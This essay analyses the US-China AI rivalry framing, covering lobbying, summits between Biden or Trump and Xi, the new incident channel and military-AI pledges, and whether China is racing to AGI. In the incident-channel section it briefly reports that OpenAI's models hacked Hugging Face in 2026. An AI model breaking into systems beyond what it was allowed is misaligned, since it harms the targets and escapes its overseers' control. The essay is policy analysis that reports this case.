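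Companies have tried to make voters care about the race. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians in 2024 that a state safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million that year, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China. The companies would have had less reason to spend so much on this message if voters had already been demanding faster AI to beat China, though advertisers do sometimes promote ideas that are already popular.

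The framing may be more useful for holding a party together than for winning over the whole public. In August 2025, Ball described the political right as divided over AI. Some wanted technology companies left alone. Others distrusted them for their economic power, their effect on children or their treatment of Trump in his first term. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, thought AI would destroy the jobs of the people who had elected Trump.

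These groups disagree about OpenAI and Google, but they can all oppose Beijing. Ball said he looked for ways to bring different coalitions together when he wrote the Action Plan, and a contest with China is an obvious way to do that. Democrats are also divided, with some criticizing big technology companies and others wanting government to invest in them.

A coalition of this kind could sustain the framing without much public enthusiasm for AI, but it would not make people welcome the consequences. Ball expected hostility to AI to appear mainly as local campaigns against data centers, where voters can object to a building near their homes without taking a position on China.

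## Talks with Beijing on AI under Biden and Trump

Biden discussed the dangers of AI with Xi Jinping in 2023, and Trump did so in 2026, even though officials, companies and members of Congress found the contest with China a useful argument. These talks suggest that neither president thought the rivalry framing ruled out cooperation on shared risks.

| Meeting | Who took part | AI on the agenda | What the governments put in writing | What followed |
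|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Risks of advanced AI | A plan for talks between officials | Geneva, six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Diplomats and security officials | Safety, misuse, American restrictions | Separate accounts, no joint statement | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | AI and nuclear weapons | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No public method of checking |
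| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | One technology issue among several | A relationship of "strategic stability" | New York, four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Finance and trade officials, then Trump and Xi | Misuse, warnings about incidents | A dialogue and an incident channel | A plan to talk again in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Guardrails, military AI | Nothing on military AI | A further meeting due in mid-December |

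### Biden's talks

In early November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI safety. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Chhabra had been in the small group that argued for the October 2022 chip controls. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Each government published its own account, and they held no second round in Biden's remaining eight months in office.

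China did not join the statement that governments issued at the Seoul AI summit a week after the Geneva talks, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. But the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the summit's pledges for companies.

The two governments probably had enough shared concerns about AI to discuss. *Promising Topics* compared 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, labelled passages by the risk they described, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The sample had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones and ended in April 2024. Broad categories can also hide disagreements, such as the different meanings of "safety" that Guo and Zhang found in Washington and Beijing.

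Biden's clearest result came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where he and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Pentagon had already made the same commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so the main new element was Xi's agreement.

The understanding is also narrow because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a nuclear strike in response, a human would still have controlled the decision. Neither government offered to let the other inspect its command systems, which a nuclear power would be very reluctant to show a rival.

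### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. The two sides defined this doctrine, a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit based it on fairness and reciprocity, whereas the Chinese list of results from September put "respect" first.

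The Beijing summit seems to have done more to prepare for talks on AI than to settle anything about it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Specialists writing in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks first, then covers AI in a single sentence. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump, since the Geneva talks had taken place 28 months earlier.

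Biden sent people who worked on technology and security to discuss AI with Beijing, while Trump gave the subject to the people negotiating tariffs. This change gave AI a regular place in high-level talks, but it also made it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for concessions on soybeans or chips.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' nearly identical texts on AI side by side. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and has the next exchange taking place "by" November 2026, while the Chinese government's text has "AI Dialogue" and "in" November.

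The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which reproduces Beijing's list, mentions neither the agreement nor the term. Both countries' written records include the AI dialogue and the channel, and the dialogue is seventh on Beijing's list.

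Each side also described the private conversation in a way that suited it. People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Trump stressed the importance of dialogue on a technology that affects humanity's future. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) cites a Chinese account in which Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither government committed to this in its published text.

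### How an incident channel would work

The channel is meant to let one government quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions comparisons with the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain.

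Something like the intended case had already occurred inside the United States in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States was attacking China. A prompt call from Washington might have prevented retaliation.

That call would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to blame a runaway model, so the warning would need evidence, such as records of what the model did. Companies and intelligence agencies might not want to share those records with a foreign government.

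### Trump's guardrail and Bessent's proposal

The incident channel began as an American proposal at the New York talks, where Bessent's team suggested an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

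On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up".

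The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. A guardrail usually means a rule about what developers may build or release, whereas Bessent's channel would be used to tell another government about something that had already gone wrong. Governments can agree to notify each other without agreeing on rules for developers. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar distinction after the summit, when he supported dialogue with China but wrote that it could not "drift toward global governance".

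This distinction has a practical weakness, because Washington can't promptly warn Beijing about an accident at an American company unless the company promptly tells Washington. That requires either a reporting rule or a promise that companies keep even when doing so embarrasses them, and both are closer to a guardrail than to prosecuting people afterwards.

Bessent's proposal was also much smaller than what some American companies wanted. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested three steps to the UN Security Council. Countries would first agree on something easy, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system. The American proposal was for an alert system between two countries only, without the harder work of agreeing on limits and checking them.

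### The Shenzhen claims

Trump's public position was no clearer in Shenzhen on 19 November. As in September, he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Trump also said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

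The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim in a television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

These are very different commitments. Some naval guns already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because that would take too long. A rule about "any" decision would forbid this, while a rule about "major" operations would probably allow it, along with much other automated targeting.

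Voice of America reported that Bessent's agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden's nuclear understanding covers far fewer weapons, but both governments put it in writing, so for now it is the firmer commitment. Bessent's agreement would matter more if both armies followed it.

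There is also little sign of follow-up to the September agreements. Earlier in November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Reuters report on Shenzhen carried by AsiaOne does not mention a meeting of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

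### Why the two governments talk

The rivalry framing may be weakening. Trump and Xi held three summits in about six months, and Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to guard against each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued its working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

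Trump became warmer towards Xi but kept describing AI as a race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that September, "Whoever wins with AI wins". In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition with China would not affect the agreement. He seems to think the two countries can race and still agree on a few precautions.

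A second, closely related explanation is that countries hold talks because they are rivals. Friendly countries don't need a hotline to convince each other that a cyberattack was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while they were still building weapons. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) read the Beijing summit this way, expecting later meetings to limit risks and manage tensions while the competition stayed unchanged.

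On this account, a faster race makes talks more useful because rushed systems fail more often and each side is quicker to suspect the other. The race also explains why the talks produce so little. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

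A third possible explanation is that Trump wants good relations with Xi while agencies and Congress continue the rivalry. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the Beijing visit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran, the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and prosecutors charged a California mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

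Most of those actions had little to do with AI. The exception was a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, but Kratsios wrote it, and he works for the president. The Treasury also doesn't fit the division between a friendly leader and hostile agencies. Bessent ran the talks with He Lifeng but also backed the chip restrictions the Commerce Department issued three days before Shenzhen.

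Biden's team had the same overlap, as Chhabra helped design the chip controls and then led the talks in Geneva. Under both presidents, some of the people responsible for competing with China were also responsible for talking to it. This supports the idea that rivals talk because they are rivals, and suggests that officials saw no contradiction between the two jobs. The division between leaders and others fits Congress better, because members of both parties kept pressing for tighter chip controls while Trump held summits.

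### How much the talks count against structural causes

The record of talks fits fairly well with a moderate structural explanation, in which China's power pushes any American president to compete while the danger of an accident between two nuclear powers pushes the same president to keep in touch. The record is strong evidence against a stricter version, in which any gain in AI for one country is an equal loss for the other, because neither president would then have had a reason to seek talks.

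Biden and Trump combined talks with chip controls in much the same way. Biden tightened the chip rules about four weeks before he met Xi in California and again about two weeks after they met in Lima, and Trump tightened them just before Shenzhen. Because both parties followed this practice, it could well have a structural cause. But the likeness is only partial, since Trump also approved sales of H200 chips to China, which Biden's rules would not have allowed.

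The moderate explanation also has a weakness, because it fits too many outcomes. China was a powerful rival throughout the 28 months between Geneva and New York, when the two governments held no formal AI dialogue, and it was still a powerful rival when they resumed, so its power can't explain the timing. Better candidates are the growing ability of AI models to break into computers, Trump's wish to preserve the trade truce, and public warnings from AI executives in the weeks before the Washington summit.

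CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) adds that Beijing hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls, which gave it a reason to welcome almost any dialogue.

The presidents' preferences are clearest in their dealings with other countries. In 2024, Biden's diplomats led a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. Two years later, Trump told the same assembly that he rejected global control of AI, while accepting a private channel with Beijing. Both approaches were compatible with the China rivalry, so the rivalry can't explain why Trump chose the second.

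None of these talks has yet required either country to give up anything it wanted. The nuclear understanding matched existing American policy, and the incident channel leaves companies free to build what they like. Such undemanding agreements are to be expected from two governments that still intend to win. Amodei's second step would be harder, because verifying a promise about AI would require each government to let the other learn something about its best models.

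## Whether China's conduct explains the framing

The simplest explanation for why the framing continued from Biden to Trump is that both dealt with the same China and described what they saw. But China could come close to the American lead in AI without trying to win the contest Americans have in mind, so its abilities and its aims need separate evidence.

### DeepSeek's release and its reception

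On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January American shares lost over $1 trillion, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025).

DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and OpenAI had said little about how o1 worked. DeepSeek also seemed to have spent very little. It reported that training V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million. Meyer points out that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that some people suspected DeepSeek of having better chips than it admitted.

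Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he said had to focus on "competing to win". Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also saw a cheaper method as "a positive", because American companies might find the same solution and save billions. David Sacks took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, arguing that China had not put similar restrictions on its own companies. Meyer notes that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

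The dates also count against Sacks's account. DeepSeek gave the White House a new argument for a decision it had already made. Republicans had attacked the order in their 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out, a week before the markets reacted.

### How close China has come

Later Chinese models showed that DeepSeek's success was not a fluke. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the average performance gap between American and Chinese models at 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for coding agents. By October, China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

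These percentages can understate differences between models, as CAISI's eight-month estimate in May suggests. Suppose the best American model solves 95 of 100 test problems and the best Chinese model solves 89, about 6 percent fewer. The Chinese model then fails more than twice as many problems, 11 compared with 5.

The gap may also be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the copying of better models. This would fit a January 2025 forecast by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who told Meyer that the chip controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

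China is a strong competitor despite being a few months behind the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of any one Chinese company would matter little. The simple explanation therefore holds up well on ability, and any president would have noticed such a competitor.

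### What China's government plans and pays for

China's aims are harder to establish. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. This is good evidence that China's conduct explains the framing, because the Chinese plan came first.

More recent plans are mostly about using AI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it.

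Spending shows a similar difference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics, announced through the state-owned Bank of China, as a sign that Beijing is becoming more interested in the race. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026 alone, more than four times as much.

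China's armed forces give Washington a more direct reason to worry. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Biden's advisers argued for chip controls partly because China's military was using American chips. There is little public evidence on how well Chinese military AI works, but AI can be useful to an army without being AGI. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy a target without a person's explicit permission. Any American president could reasonably want to keep good chips from a rival army, whether or not that rival was trying to build AGI.

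### The argument that American companies are racing each other

Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, written in 2025 with the researcher Kristy Loke, accepts that the two countries are rivals but denies that they are racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had already made part of the case in an essay that Amadori and colleagues quote. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

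1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
2. The leading American companies say they are trying to build AGI, and are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it.
3. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential advisers doubt that it is close.
4. So the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

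The third premise rests on Chinese policy documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite a 2024 resolution on reform, drafted by Xi and other Politburo members, which is about economic development and China's dependence on foreign technology. They also found no sign of a large state project to build AGI, comparable to the Manhattan Project.

A problem with the comparison is that the second premise is about companies and the third is about a government. The American government had no such project either. A congressional commission proposed one in 2024, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observed that the idea had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy. And the heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have said they want AGI, according to Transformer.

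Transformer argues that Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on computing, whatever it wants to build. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, China's modest aims are partly a result of American chip controls and could become more ambitious if its chip supply improved.

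The argument therefore seems persuasive about the Chinese state but only partly right about Chinese companies, some of which are probably pursuing the same goal as American companies with much less money.

### Could China be racing in secret?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence by comparing AI with the nuclear arms race. That race involved intense secrecy and tight control of technology, and according to the paper, neither is yet evident at that level in AI. The paper also argues that China doesn't talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It adds that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

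China's public conduct may not reveal its aims, since a government that hoped to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to hide the attempt, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that policy debates in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer what officials want from public messages and successive versions of rules.

A secret AI programme would be hard to hide completely because it would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by Beijing to bring computing power together under the state, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious national AGI project. Chinese companies also give away strong models, which would be surprising in a secret race, although they could be keeping better ones back. However, Amadori and colleagues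 cite reports that officials warned leading Chinese AI figures not to travel to the United States, in case Americans pressed them for secrets or detained them. Those warnings would make sense whether China had a secret programme or just valuable companies to protect.

The quiet public record should therefore slightly lower one's estimate of the chance that China has a secret programme. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts at 50 percent, and that the chance of a record this quiet is 80 percent if a programme exists and 95 percent if it doesn't. The estimate then falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. Someone who began with strong suspicions about Beijing could keep most of them, but the silence shouldn't make them more suspicious.

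The sceptics' works are also less independent of each other than they look. The superintelligence paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which doubts that such a race is under way, and Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Agreement from specialists outside this group is therefore stronger evidence.

### Frontier models and factory floors

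In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that Chinese officials take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. American companies, he says, want to be first to build systems that can do any intellectual task.

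Industrial robots illustrate this difference. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

The two countries may compete just as much even though their goals differ. R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser who joined Chan in the Brookings discussion, compared China's approach to its success with 5G mobile networks, when other countries came to depend on Chinese equipment. He said that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. If power comes from using AI widely, the United States could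 reach AGI first and still lose customers and influence to China.

Edelman also disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about where the idea of a race is more deeply rooted. He thinks that in the United States it is more of a justification added to policies afterwards, whereas in China it is "more baked into" politics and economics. He may mean a different race, one for self-sufficiency and economic strength.

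The rivalry framing need not describe a race to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument counts heavily against the version in which the first country to reach AGI wins everything, a belief that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* connects to the American chip controls. The argument is much weaker against the version Sacks prefers, in which America wins if the world runs on American technology, because China plainly does compete with America for technology customers.

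### Whether talk of a race can start one

Even if China is not racing to AGI now, Americans might persuade it to. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through what people do because of it. The mechanism resembles what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma:

1. American officials believe that China is racing, so they invest faster and restrict its access to chips.
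2. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back, and invest more in their own chips and models.
3. American officials take the Chinese investment as proof that the race is real.
4. They invest and restrict more, and the cycle repeats.

This loop can occur even if neither government wants a race. Liu and Widder's loop required only that American officials react to their own policies, while this one also requires China to respond.

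Some of that response is visible. Chan told Brookings that export controls have slowed Chinese laboratories but have also encouraged Beijing to build its own chip supply chain. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes the same cycle. A state magazine can be expected to blame American restrictions, but the article also concedes that the technological rivalry is real. Transformer gives a smaller example from a Shanghai conference in July 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

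Talk of an AI race may also change what Americans are willing to risk. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI in many of its systems, he wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match its users'. Arbel and Tokson quote this as a sign that the race weakens caution.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that developing AI faster may not increase America's lead, because knowledge about AI spreads easily. Once OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek knew where to put its effort. Anthropic has since accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Such copying helps a company follow closely, but is probably less useful for overtaking. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads can last for decades in fields such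 as advanced chipmaking machines, where the skill lies in manufacturing. They also consider whether self-improving AI could create a lasting lead, but doubt that the gains would keep compounding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes that possibility more seriously, because AI agents already do so much of the engineering behind new AI.

So far, the argument that American race talk is self-fulfilling is better supported for chips than for superintelligence. Four years after Biden's first chip controls, China is trying hard to make its own chips but has no publicly known crash programme for AGI. Most of the race talk also began after Beijing had decided it wanted to lead in AI by 2030, so the talk can't have created the whole competition.

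If the argument is even partly right, China's conduct can't fully explain the framing, because the framing helped cause some of that conduct. The Chinese chip factories that an American official in 2026 might cite as evidence of a race are partly a response to American policy.

### Checking the framing against the dates

When China's conduct changes, the rivalry framing should change too if it is a response to that conduct, but stay much the same if it comes mainly from American politics.

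The framing was in place before DeepSeek released its R1 model. Trump signed his first AI order in 2019. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Biden introduced chip controls in 2022, and five days before R1 came out he said that America, not China, must lead in AI. On 21 January 2025, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War".

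| Date | Change in China | What Americans said |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Fears of losing an AI race begin |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Officials already spoke of a contest, and now sound more urgent |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan mentions general AI only cautiously | Race language continues |
| June 2026 | Performance gap falls to 6 percent | Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that America "cannot lose" |
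| November 2026 | Chinese models may be falling further behind | Bessent says American companies must keep their lead |

R1 made the race seem closer, and Schumer and others treated it as a warning. But people mostly used it to support what they already wanted. Sacks saw a case for deregulation, and supporters of export controls saw a case for tighter ones. In July 2026, after further Chinese advances, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. Officials were again debating how to beat China, but there was little sign that they had reconsidered whether to try.

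Chinese successes in AI strengthen the rivalry framing, while cautious Chinese plans and reports of a growing US lead don't seem to weaken it. This favours a domestic explanation, since companies and politicians who find the framing useful can cite either kind of news to support it. The evidence is not decisive, because a country can worry about losing its lead whether that lead is three months or nine. China has also never come close to dropping out of AI since 2017, so nobody has seen how Washington would talk about a weak competitor.

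Skill at AI is not enough to make a country the rival in this framing. Britain, a rough comparison, is home to much of Google DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, yet neither Biden nor Trump said that America had to beat Britain. American officials already saw China as a military and economic challenger, and they would probably have worried about its AI even if its plans for the technology had been entirely civilian.
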